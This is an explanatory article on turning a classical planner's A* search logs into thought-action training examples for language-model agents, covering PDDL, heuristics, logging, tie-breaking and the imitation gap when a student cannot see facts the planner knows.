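# Turning a classical planner's search tree into thought-action examples for language-model agents

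## Planners, search trees and agents that write a thought before each action

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. A classical planner is a program that does this by search. It takes a formal description of a small world and works out which situations each action would lead to, until it finds one that satisfies the goal. A language-model agent, by contrast, is a large language model running in a loop with an environment. The model writes an action as text, the environment returns a result as text, and the model writes the next action. Many such agents write a short piece of reasoning, called a thought, before they act.

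A planner can supply training examples for such an agent. As it searches for a plan, it can record each state it generates, along with the previous state and the action that led to the new one. This record, the search tree, contains side branches and dead ends as well as the plan. A researcher can cut the tree into short examples, have one language model (the annotator model) write a thought before each action, and train another (the student model) on the results. *Who Sees What?* (Annese, Patania and colleagues, 2025) does this with the planner Fast Downward, taking three kinds of example from its trees: paths to the goal, paths to states where the agent learns something new, and single decisions compared with their alternatives.

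### What a planning problem contains

*Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) gives the standard definition of a classical planning problem. The problem has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some goal states. Each state has a set of applicable actions, and every action has a positive cost. A transition function gives the one state that results from taking a given action in a given state. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a goal state. An optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost. The definition assumes that actions always have the same result and that the planner has complete information about the state. The second assumption becomes a problem when the student is an agent that cannot see everything.

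Strips, a planning formalism from the 1970s, describes a problem without listing every state. A state is a set of atoms, which are simple facts such as "the truck is in Paris". An action has three lists of atoms. Its preconditions must all hold before an agent can take it, its add list gives the atoms that become true, and its delete list gives those that stop being true. The goal is also a set of atoms, and any state that contains all of them satisfies it.

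Planners today mostly read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, date to 1998. A PDDL problem comes as two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (the properties and relations that can hold) and the actions. The task file names the actual objects and gives the initial state and the goal. An action for driving a truck might look like this:

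```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

PDDL has no separate delete list, so the last line deletes the truck's old location by negating it. If a task file specifies that a truck and a package start in Paris and that the package must end up in London, the plan is to load the package, drive the truck to London and unload the package.

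The number of states in such problems grows quickly as objects are added. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, uses a delivery task with two parcels, three cars and a truck. Each parcel can be at one of seven places or in one of the four vehicles. The two cars in the first city can each be at four places, the third car at three, and the truck at two. This gives 11,616 states, and a third parcel would raise the total to 127,776. Examining every state soon becomes impractical, so a planner needs a way to choose which state to examine next.

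### How A* searches

The search algorithm that Annese and colleagues used is a good deal older than PDDL. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, called it A*. For each state n that it has reached, A* keeps two numbers. The first, g(n), is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n. The second, h(n), is an estimate of the cost-to-go, meaning the cheapest remaining cost from n to a goal; the function that supplies this estimate is the heuristic. Their sum,

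f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

estimates the cost of a whole plan that passes through n.

A* also keeps two lists of states. The open list holds states that A* has generated but not yet expanded, and the closed list holds states that it has expanded by computing their successors.

1. Put the start state on the open list and compute its f.
2. Pick the open state with the smallest f. If several tie, prefer a goal state.
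3. If the state is a goal, stop.
4. Otherwise move it to the closed list and expand it. Give each new successor an f value, a place on the open list and a pointer back to the state it came from. If A* had already reached a successor by a dearer path, replace the old cost and pointer, and reopen the state if it was closed. Return to step 2.

To read off the solution path, the planner follows the pointers back from the goal to the start.

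Hart and colleagues work through a small example. The start node has an arc to n₁ with cost 3 and an arc to n₂ with cost 7. A* expands n₁ and finds arcs to n₃ with cost 2 and to n₂ with cost 3. So g(n₃) is 5, g(n₂) drops from 7 to 6, and the pointer from n₂ now leads to n₁ instead of the start.

A* stops only when it picks a goal state in step 2, not when it first generates one in step 4. The first path it finds to a goal may not be optimal, so stopping in step 4 would lose the guarantee of an optimal path.

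That guarantee also needs the heuristic to be admissible, which means that h(n) is never higher than the true cost-to-go. For a route between cities, the straight-line distance is admissible, because no road is shorter than a straight line. To see why admissibility matters, suppose an optimal plan costs C. Until A* stops, the open list always contains some state m on that plan's path with the correct value of g. Since h(m) is no more than the true remaining cost, f(m) is at most C. If A* were about to stop at a goal by a path that costs more than C, f at that goal would also be above C, because h is 0 there and f equals g. A* would therefore pick m first, since m has the smaller f.

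An h that is zero everywhere is also admissible, but it gives A* no guidance toward the goal. A* generally expands fewer states when an admissible h is closer to the true cost-to-go.

### Fast Downward and the heuristic h_max

A route planner can measure distances on a map, but a general planner has only the PDDL files and must derive its heuristic from them. Bonet and Geffner start from a simplified problem in which actions delete nothing. After a truck drives from Paris to London, for example, it is in both cities. Every plan that solves the real problem also solves the simplified one, so the shortest plan for the simplified problem is never longer than the shortest real plan. But finding that shortest simplified plan is NP-hard, which makes it impractical to solve the simplified problem exactly at every state.

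They therefore estimate the cost of one atom at a time. An atom that already holds costs 0. Any other atom costs 1 plus the cost of the preconditions of the cheapest action that adds it. What remains is to put a price on a set of atoms, such as a list of preconditions or the goal. The heuristic h_max uses the most expensive atom in the set and ignores the rest:

h_max(s) = the largest cost, starting from state s, of any single goal atom.

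In the earlier example of the package in Paris, having the truck in London costs 1 (drive), and having the package in the truck costs 1 (load). Unloading in London needs both, so h_max estimates the cost of the goal as 1 + max(1, 1) = 2, although the real plan takes 3 actions. Bonet and Geffner also define an additive heuristic, which sums the costs and gives the correct estimate here, 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. With two packages, the additive estimate rises to 6, but the real plan needs only 5 actions because both packages share the drive. The additive heuristic is therefore not admissible, since it can overestimate. h_max still gives 2 for two packages, and it would give 2 for a hundred, where the true cost is 201.

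So h_max is admissible but often uninformative. This is a drawback in ordinary planning, because A* has to expand many states that a more informative heuristic would let it skip. It may be less of a drawback when extracting examples from the search tree, since a weak heuristic tends to produce a tree with more branches.

Annese and colleagues ran this combination in Fast Downward, a planning system that searches forward from the initial state. Before searching, it translates the PDDL facts into variables that can take several values. In the delivery task, one variable for the location of parcel 1, with eleven possible values, replaces eleven true-or-false facts. Helmert, who built Fast Downward, reports that it won the classical track of the 2004 International Planning Competition. He designed it around a different heuristic, which exploits the one-way dependence of parcels on vehicles. Running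 it as A* with h_max is slower, but the solution paths it finds have the lowest possible cost.

### Thought, action, observation

The student is usually some version of ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*. An ordinary agent chooses an action from the set the environment accepts, based on a context of everything observed and done so far. ReAct adds all of language to that set, so the agent can also "act" by writing a sentence, called a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or produce an observation, but it joins the context, where it can influence what the model writes next. The agent then takes an ordinary action, the environment returns an observation, and the loop starts again. For question answering, Yao and colleagues put a thought before every action, but for long household tasks they let the model decide when to write one.

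On ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and handles objects in a simulated home, the best ReAct prompt in the original study solved 71% of 134 unseen games. The best prompt made from the same examples without the thoughts solved 45%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain ReAct's performance. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the example problems in the prompt resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact percentages matter little today, but the disagreement still matters for anyone distilling a planner. If performance depends mostly on resemblance, a carefully written thought may add little to an example beyond the actions it accompanies.

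Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) make a different criticism of ReAct in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, one that relates more directly to planners. They object that a ReAct agent writes a single continuation without weighing the alternatives at each step. Their agent searches while it works. It samples several actions, tries them, scores the results and goes back to a better branch. This requires an environment that allows going back. Many text tasks do, since one can paste in the earlier text and start from there, but an agent cannot unsend an email. A planner searches in advance, inside a model of the world, where trying a bad action uses only computing time.

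### Learning from a prompt or by fine-tuning

The student model can receive examples in two ways. The simpler is to put them in the prompt, before the new task. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt. Annese and colleagues used only this method, although they describe the agent as "trained" on examples.

The other route is fine-tuning, which does change the weights. The usual objective is the imitation loss, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write as

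L(θ) = − Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Here sᵢ is a state in the examples, aᵢ is the action the teacher took there, and π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to that action. An example adds about 0.11 to the loss if the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, which makes the teacher's choices more likely. If the training text includes thoughts, the student learns to reproduce those as well.

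Early evidence suggests that whether prompting or fine-tuning works better depends on the model. Yao and colleagues compared four methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. When they prompted models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four. When they fine-tuned the same models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct was the best, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. Those trajectories came from a larger language model, so the result doesn't show how well planner-made examples would work. Yao and colleagues also identify the limit on prompt length as a problem for tasks with many possible actions.

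According to Zhang and colleagues, most current language agents are fine-tuned on a teacher's actions, which leaves them brittle for two reasons. First, the agent eventually makes a move that the teacher would not have made and lands in a state that no example covers, and errors pile up from there. Second, the agent has never observed what happens after any action except the teacher's. A search tree might help with the second problem because it contains the results of actions that the planner tried and left out of the plan.

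### Why not simply call the planner?

Often the agent should just run the planner. When someone has already written the PDDL files, a planner is fast and uses little compute, and any plan it returns is valid.

Language models can now also plan from PDDL files. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, and gave the models the PDDL text without any tools. They ran each task a second time with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a planner but removes hints a model might take from a word like "truck".

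| Solver | Type | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |

Results differ widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the best planner solved 38, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory to run. Planners also keep a clear lead when the task is to find an optimal plan rather than any valid plan.

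Smaller models are further behind classical planners. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Fast Downward and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they chose to keep costs down, 180 seconds for each of 102 block-stacking tasks. Fast Downward solved 85.3%. Haiku solved 63.7% when it wrote whole plans and 66.7% when it took one action at a time in a simulator and saw each result. Acting step by step used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task as writing whole plans.

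The case for distillation rests mainly on tasks that have no formal model, such as those of a household robot that isn't given a list of what is in every drawer. Hamm and Ajanovic point out that classical planners need the problem in a rigid formal structure, which limits their use when the task is given in ordinary language. Göbel and colleagues note that in open-ended settings an agent has no formal transition model and has to infer the state of the world from text.

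A common compromise is to have the language model translate the task into PDDL for a planner to solve. The planner's guarantees still hold, but only for the translated problem, and the model may lack facts that the translation needs. For example, if the agent cannot see inside a drawer, any contents the model lists in the PDDL file are a guess.

Distillation uses the formal model only to create training examples. The people who build the practice environments know everything about them, so they can write the PDDL, run the planner, and turn its search into examples. The student then works in environments for which nobody has written PDDL. This is useful only if what the student learns in the practice environments transfers to the new ones, which is an empirical question.

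Examples from a planner may also help train language models, at least smaller ones. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning did better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly any better at judging whether a state can be reached or which facts must hold at some point in every plan. A planner's search settles questions of reachability, but it is much less certain that a few written-out pieces of that search would teach a model to answer them.

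### A world with two boxes

The calculations in later sections use a very small world. An agent stands at position 0 on a line, with a closed box at −1 (the left box) and another at +2 (the right box). A key is in one of the boxes, with equal probability for each. The agent's goal is to hold the key. It has four kinds of action, each with a cost of 1.

| Action | When it is possible | What happens |
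|---|---|---|
| Move | always | the agent shifts one position left or right |
| Open | the agent is at a closed box | the box opens and the agent sees whether the key is inside |
| Take | the agent is at an open box with the key in it | the agent holds the key |
| Ask | anywhere | the agent gets a truthful answer about which box has the key |

A classical planner needs a complete initial state, so anyone who writes this world in PDDL must place the key in one of the two boxes. This gives two possible task files, one with the key on the left and one with the key on the right, and a planner that reads either file has the key's location from the start. The agent has neither file, only a belief, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the facts it cannot see. At the start, that belief is 1/2 for each box.

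## Recording the planner's search

A planner usually returns a plan and a few statistics, so a researcher who wants to turn its search into examples has to modify it to log its steps. Linköping University in Sweden teaches with a version of Fast Downward that does this. Its manual, *Fast Downward with Logging*, says this version was built because the original, like most planners, outputs little about how it searched.

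Recording replaced paths and the order of events requires a log written during the search. Reading the planner's memory at the end would be simpler, but that information is gone by then. Fast Downward keeps one record for each state, with one parent, one action and one cost. The functions that write this record are in Saarland University's *search_space.h*, a source file from a course version of the planner. When the planner finds a lower-cost path to a state, it overwrites the old parent.

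### What to log

The log should have an entry for each state the planner generates, containing the state's number, the facts that hold in it, its parent's number, the action that led to it, and its g and h values. A second entry marks when the planner expands the state. LiU's *Fast Downward Visualiser* documents a display with nearly the same items, but with f in place of g. The parent and the action make it possible to trace a path to any state in the tree, not only to the goal. The g and h values explain why the planner expanded one state before another.

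The log can contain every available action and its result for a state that the planner expanded, but only the state and its h for one that it generated without expanding. These unexpanded states can make up most of a large tree. The Fast Downward (2009) issue tracker has the output of one search on a lift-scheduling task. By the time f reached 47, that search had computed h for 551,962 states but had expanded only 52,462 of them.

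A record of the search can easily miss duplicate states. If the agent moves right and then left, it returns to a state that the planner already has. *Eager vs. Lazy Duplicate Detection in A\** (Suzuki and Fukunaga, 2026) describes how Fast Downward immediately discards such a successor unless the new route has a lower path cost. That makes sense for a planner, but an example that compares all the actions at a state needs the discarded successors too, because without them moving back would seem impossible rather than pointless.

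Impossible actions are missing because Fast Downward considers only actions whose preconditions hold, and the counters in Saarland University's *search_statistics.h* cover only those. Recording the others would require adding code that tests every action and notes which precondition failed. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trains a model to explain why each action in a plan is valid. In its block-stacking domain, for example, the agent can pick up a block only if the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the agent's hand is empty. A log of rejected actions could add useful training examples of invalid actions, each with the precondition it failed.

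Fast Downward gives its internal variables names like "var" followed by a number, so a log has to be translated back into the original facts before a language model can interpret it. Logging also makes the planner considerably slower, according to LiU's manual, which recommends compressing the log.

### The planner that Annese and colleagues modified

Annese and colleagues built a simulated household in PDDL, with a desk, a shelf, drawers and containers that can be open or closed. One agent, the Director, knows which object is the target, and another, the Matcher, has to fetch it. Annese and colleagues ran A* with h_max in a version of Fast Downward they had modified to output every action it evaluated during the search, and then rebuilt a tree from that output.

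The paper calls the search tree complete, which can only mean that it contains everything the search evaluated. A* stops when it selects a goal state, so the tree leaves out any states the planner had not generated by then. The paper also doesn't list the logged fields, so anyone repeating the work has to decide how to handle duplicates and impossible actions.

Of their three kinds of example, only the goal-directed kind doesn't need side branches. An information-seeking example needs a path to a state where the agent learns something, and that state may be off the solution path. A local-decision example needs the alternatives at a state, preferably with some information about where they lead. Whether the tree contains these side branches depends largely on the heuristic.

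### How the heuristic decides what data exist

The two-box world makes this easy to check. Take the task file with the key in the right box, limit the line to the four positions from −1 to +2, and leave out the Ask action, which a planner with the key's location has no use for. At the start, h_max gives a cost of 2 for being at the right box, 3 for having that box open, and 4 for holding the key. So h is 4, which is also the true cost. The log of A* with h_max, leaving out two duplicates, looks like this:

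| No. | Parent | Action | Resulting state | g | h | f | Expanded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | at 0, both boxes closed | 0 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | move left | at −1, both boxes closed | 1 | 5 | 6 | no |
| 2 | 0 | move right | at +1, both boxes closed | 1 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | move right | at +2, both boxes closed | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | open | at +2, right box open | 3 | 1 | 4 | yes |
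| 5 | 4 | move left | at +1, right box open | 4 | 2 | 6 | no |
| 6 | 4 | take | holding the key | 4 | 0 | 4 | goal |

A* expands four states before it selects the goal, and all four are on the solution path. Moving to the left box leads to a state with an f of 6, which the planner never expands, so the log doesn't include opening that box. A researcher could extract one goal-directed example of four actions from this tree and a few comparisons in which each alternative is a single step, but no example of looking in a box and finding it empty.

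Now set h to 0 everywhere, so that A* simply expands states in order of their distance from the start. It must expand every state that it can reach at a cost below 4. There are seven of these, the four from before plus three on the left:

- the agent at the closed left box
- the agent at the left box after opening it
- the agent back at 0 with the left box open

Depending on how it breaks ties, it may expand up to two more. This tree does contain the opening of the empty box. (Fast Downward's own "blind" setting is slightly better informed than h = 0, because it gives every non-goal state the cost of the cheapest action. Here it would expand six or seven states.)

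Corrêa, Pereira and Ritt state in *Analyzing Tie-Breaking Strategies for the A\* Algorithm* that A\* with an admissible heuristic expands all states whose f is below the optimal cost, and sometimes also states whose f equals it. A better heuristic raises f for states off the optimal path, so fewer of them fall below the optimal cost. If h is exact, none do, and tie-breaking determines which states with f equal to the optimal cost are expanded. A more efficient planner therefore leaves less to extract beyond its solution.

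Although h_max is usually a weak heuristic, it is exact here because each step on the way to the key depends on the one before, so its estimate omits no steps. In a task with many separate goals, the same planner with the same settings could produce thousands of side branches. The amount of data therefore varies between tasks for reasons that have little to do with how instructive each task is.

One remedy is to select tasks by how much searching they cause. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) trained a language model on logs of best-first search. For their grid-navigation tasks, they kept only grids on which the search expanded at least 1.3 times as many states as the plan had steps. By this rule, the two-box task would be excluded with h_max (4 expansions for a 4-step plan) and kept with h = 0 (7 expansions for a 4-step plan). Two other remedies are to use a worse heuristic on purpose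 and to let the planner continue after it has found the goal. Both take extra computing time, which is manageable in small practice worlds.

Annese and colleagues' tasks were small. The planner solved them in one to three actions, with an average of 2.14. Goal-directed examples from such tasks can't show much planning, so most of what an example could add would have to come from the branches of the search tree.

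### Estimates in place of true costs

A log from A* with h_max gives exact costs from the start, but not to the goal. Once A* expands a state, its g is the cheapest cost of reaching it from the start. Malte Helmert explained this in reply to Lee (2022), in *Astar reopens nodes with consistent heuristics*, a thread on the Fast Downward mailing list. It holds for any consistent heuristic, meaning one whose estimate never falls by more than the cost of the action taken, and h_max is consistent.

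On the solution path, the cost-to-go is the total cost of the plan minus g. Away from that path, the log contains only h, a lower bound that can be far too low, as it was with the two packages. This problem doesn't appear in the two-box world because h_max happens to be exact there.

This matters most for examples of single decisions, which are supposed to show the best action at a state. Suppose a task has two goal atoms, with costs of 5 and 3. An action that reduces the second cost to 2 leaves h_max at 5, as does an action that achieves nothing. The two resulting states have the same f, so the log doesn't show that the first action is better. If an example labels one of these actions correct, the label may be wrong, and the annotator model will still be asked to justify it.

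Finding the best action at such a state requires solving the task again from there. For each available action, the planner computes the lowest-cost plan from the resulting state. The best action is the one with the lowest sum of its own cost and the cost of that plan. Ten off-path states with four actions each would require forty more searches. Annese and colleagues say their local-decision examples contain the locally optimal action at each state the planner visited, but they don't mention any further searches to determine which action is optimal at states off the solution path.

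Researchers who train neural networks as heuristics have the same difficulty, because they need states labelled with costs-to-go. *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (2022) works backward from the goal, so each sampled state comes with the length of at least one route to the goal. That route may not be the shortest, and long backward walks can badly overestimate the cost. The study therefore limits their depth and corrects the estimates when the same state, or a neighbouring one, appears in more than one sample. A similar correction could improve the labels from a forward search, though it would not replace solving again where an exact answer is feasible to compute.

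### Ties

When several open states have the same f, the planner needs a rule for choosing among them. Fast Downward's A* picks the state with the smallest h and, if there is still a tie, the one that entered the open list first. The rule mostly affects the planner's speed, but a student model trained on the planner's choices can learn to follow it too. If a truck has to load two packages, both orders are equally good, but a planner with a fixed rule might always load the first-named package first. Every example would then show that order, with nothing to indicate that it is arbitrary.

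Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained models on A* logs with both fixed and random tie-breaking. In one dataset, a fixed rule broke ties and ordered successors, so each task had exactly one correct log and the model's output was simple to check token by token. In the other, they randomized both, so a task could have several correct logs, all consistent with A*'s costs and ending in an optimal plan. Random tie-breaking seems better for examples of decisions, provided that the log also marks which alternatives were equally good.

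The tie-breaking rule also affects which states are in the tree. With a consistent heuristic, A* expands the same set of states under any rule before f reaches its final value, but the rest can depend on details as small as when the planner checks for duplicates. Suzuki and Fukunaga compared checking each state when the planner generates it with checking only when the planner is about to expand it. If ties go to the oldest state, both methods expand the same states in the same order, provided that the planner treats an improved route as a new entry. If ties go to the newest state, the number of expansions can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. Anyone who publishes such a dataset should therefore report the tie-breaking rule along with the heuristic.

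### Long logs and blocked moves

Logs get long quickly. Lehnert and colleagues recorded each state with its g and h values twice, once when A* generated it and once when A* expanded it. For Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, some logs reached almost 100,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. These logs were too long to train the models on with the memory available, so the dataset includes only logs of up to 10,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues set their limit at 16,000 tokens and removed two of the four boxes from each Sokoban puzzle because the full version could take more than 5,000 expansions.

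Besides saving memory, a limit like this removes the searches with the most dead ends, because the longest logs come from the tasks in which the heuristic misled the planner most. Together with the 1.3 rule, it restricts Kang and colleagues' navigation data to tasks hard enough to need some search but not so hard that the log becomes too long. Short examples cut from a tree avoid this problem, because only disk space limits the size of the tree.

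Kang and colleagues also found that omitting impossible moves can ruin the data. Their navigation logs contain a line for each attempt to walk into a wall, and without these lines, their models failed to learn a valid way of searching during fine-tuning. In one of their sample grids, the agent reaches the goal's row, four cells to the right of the goal. The obvious next move is left, but a wall blocks it, so the search goes back to an earlier cell. If the log omits the blocked move, the search appears to abandon its most promising position for no reason.

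Kang and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Their search prefers cells closer to the goal, and a model can learn that preference from the logs only if the order of moves is consistent with it. Silently removing blocked moves makes the order inconsistent. They consider this plausible but did not test it separately. The explanation concerns models that learn to write out a whole search, but a similar problem could arise in shorter examples, where a student might see the agent take a detour and be unable to tell that the direct route was blocked.

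### Hidden facts and questions in PDDL

A PDDL author who wants examples of looking or asking has to write the agent's knowledge into the file as ordinary facts. Annese and colleagues' domain includes rules that let each agent see the contents of its own location and adjacent ones. The Director is not an agent in the planner's world and affects it only through the layout, for example when a target is placed close to where the Director stands.

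They later extended the domain with an ask action, so that the planner could include questions in its plans. In the two-box world, such an action could look like this:

```
(:action ask
  :parameters ()
  :precondition ()
  :effect (knows-key))
```

This action adds 1 to a plan's cost and brings the goal no closer, so the planner will include it only if another action requires `knows-key`. Suppose taking the key requires `knows-key`, and opening the right box also makes it true because the agent then sees the key. The lowest-cost plan still has a cost of 4 and contains no question. If opening a box requires `knows-key` instead, the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 5 and contains one question. Whoever writes the file therefore decides whether the plan includes a question when they choose which action requires `knows-key`.

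Annese and colleagues added the clarification action where they judged that ambiguity required it. The resulting plans contain exactly one question in the three types of task for which their own description gives asking for clarification as the solution, and none in the other four. The planner found the optimal way to meet a requirement they had written in, rather than detecting the agent's uncertainty. The researchers then generated examples with and without questions to test whether the questions made a difference.

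Minimizing plan cost also doesn't ensure that the agent asks at the right time. In the version of the two-box world where opening requires `knows-key`, the agent can ask before it sets off, after one step, or on arrival at the right-hand box. All three plans have a cost of 5, so the tie-breaking rule picks one. But if the agent doesn't yet know the answer and the key is on the left, asking first leads to a total cost of 4, while walking to the right-hand box and asking there leads to 8. An example cut from the plan that asks on arrival would teach the student to ask a question after it had already acted on the answer.

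A classical planner cannot represent this difference, because each action has exactly one result in a given state. Opening the left box always reveals the key in one task file and always reveals an empty box in the other. The planner cannot represent a belief of 1/2 that the key is in the left box, so it cannot compute the value of an observation. The fact `knows-key` records that the agent has received an answer, but does not allow for more than one possible answer. The plan therefore continues from the answer that is true in that file, and the log does not show what the agent should do if it receives the other one.

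## Examples from the solution path

The easiest examples to extract are those on the path that the planner returns. A short program can read this path from the log:

1. Start at the goal state and note its action and its parent.
2. Go to the parent and do the same, until there is no parent left.
3. Reverse the list.
4. Pair each action with the state the agent was in when it took that action.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong, because the log stores each action with the state it produced. In the log for the two-box world with the key on the right, state 6 (holding the key) has the action "take" and the parent 4, so "take" belongs with state 4. The path runs through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and gives four pairs:

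| State | Action |
|---|---|
| at 0, both boxes closed | move right |
| at +1, both boxes closed | move right |
| at +2, both boxes closed | open |
| at +2, right box open | take |

If the log has more than one parent for a state, the program should use the latest, which belongs to the cheapest route.

The planner's states also contain facts that the student won't have when it works alone, such as the location of the key. If the examples include these facts, the student learns to rely on them. The researcher therefore has to reduce each state to what an agent could have observed by then. The first example then becomes "at 0, both boxes closed: move right", which gives no reason for moving right rather than left.

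Goal-directed examples like these are good for teaching efficiency and order. They contain no wasted actions, and each step prepares for a later one, as when the agent opens the box before it takes the key. But they don't show what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action. They also don't show how to recover from a mistake, because the planner's path contains no mistakes. In the two-box world, the first box the agent opens always contains the key, whichever task file the planner reads, so the student never sees an open, empty box.

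Annese and colleagues describe goal-directed examples as showing efficient behaviour, assuming the agent has all the relevant information. That assumption fails in their "Hidden" task, where the Director can see the target but the Matcher cannot. The planner's solution takes two actions and includes no question. The agents they tested took three actions, one of them a question, whichever examples were in the prompt.

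### The imitation gap in the two-box world

Suppose a researcher runs the planner on both task files and trains a student on equal numbers of examples from each. The planner needs 3 actions (move, open, take) when the key is on the left and 4 when it is on the right, for an average of 3.5. Neither plan includes asking where the key is.

To the student, the two starting situations look the same. Half of the examples move left from there and half move right. If p is the probability that the student gives to moving left, its average imitation loss on this step is

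−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½, where it is 0.69. So the student that fits the examples best flips a coin. Assume, generously, that it recovers well when it finds an empty box and goes straight to the other one:

| Key | First box opened | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 3 |
| left | right | 8 |
| right | right | 4 |
| right | left | 7 |

The student averages 5.5 actions, two more than the planner's 3.5. An agent that asks first and then goes to the correct box needs 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, so one of the two extra actions comes from not knowing where the key is. The other is the imitation gap, the loss from copying a teacher that acts on facts the student cannot see.

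More training on the same examples can't close this gap, because the better strategies have a higher loss:

| What the student does first | Average actions | Imitation loss on the first step |
|---|---|---|
| flips a coin | 5.5 | 0.69 |
| always goes left | 5 | infinite |
| asks | 4.5 | infinite |

Always going left is better than flipping a coin because the left box is closer, but its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to moving right, the action in half of the examples. Asking also has infinite loss because it gives zero probability to both moves. In practice, a student that always picks its most probable action would not flip a coin, because a slight imbalance in the examples would send it left every time, for an average of 5, or right every time, for an average of 6.

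### Why the student averages its teachers

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general result. Let f(s) be what the student observes when the full state is s. The student policy with the lowest imitation loss is then

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o],

the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look like o to the student. In the two-box world, this is the average of "go left" and "go right".

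The loss can be much larger than one action. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent chooses among four doors. The first needs a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes each time. A teacher that sees behind the doors always opens the one worth 2. A student that copies the teacher can't see behind them, so it picks one of those three at random, for an average of −0.67, and never tries the code. Weihs and colleagues have the student copy the teacher only where it could have reproduced the teacher's choice, and learn from rewards elsewhere. This needs an environment that gives rewards, which a file of written examples doesn't provide.

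Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it do better than any policy without that information. The planner in the two-box world is an example, since it averages 3.5 and the best policy without its information averages 4.5. The paper gives conditions an expert must meet for a learner to find its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. When an expert doesn't meet these conditions, the paper's method also uses rewards from the environment.

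In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) derive the same average for language models and find that the remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden fact, given what the student observes. In the two-box world this is the 0.69 from above, or exactly one bit, because the student lacks the answer to one yes-or-no question.

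Letting a student act and having the teacher label the states it reaches is the usual fix for a student that strays from its examples, but it can make things worse when facts are hidden. Suppose the planner labels every position in both versions of the two-box world. At +1, the label is "move right" in one version and "move left" in the other, so the student again picks a direction at random, with equal odds. At a closed box, it is equally likely to open the box or walk away. This student takes 6 actions on average to open its first box and 9 to hold the key, compared with 5.5 for the student that copied finished paths.

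*PAST* (2026) includes a proof that uses an extreme version of this. An answer passes only if all its binary digits are the same. The teacher always passes because it repeats a random bit that the student cannot see. A student that guesses each digit passes about 0.2% of the time with ten digits. When the teacher labels the student's own strings, the labels average out to an even guess at every position. The student already guesses that way, so it learns nothing. Training the student to copy the teacher's finished strings would work perfectly here, because the first digit determines the rest.

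### Taking one's own guess as evidence

A mistake about its own actions makes the student that copies finished paths wander less. In its examples, an agent at +1 is always there because the key is on the right. So when the student happens to move right by chance, it continues as if it had learned where the key is.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a delusion. Its example also has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who always opens the correct one. A model trained to predict this expert gives each box a probability of ½. Once it has picked one, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box always had the prize in its data. This inference is correct when the model watches the expert, whose choice is evidence about the boxes, but wrong when the model chooses. In the paper's notation, P(prize in box 1 | box 1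 chosen) is 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) is still ½, where "do" marks an action that the model chose without knowing the answer.

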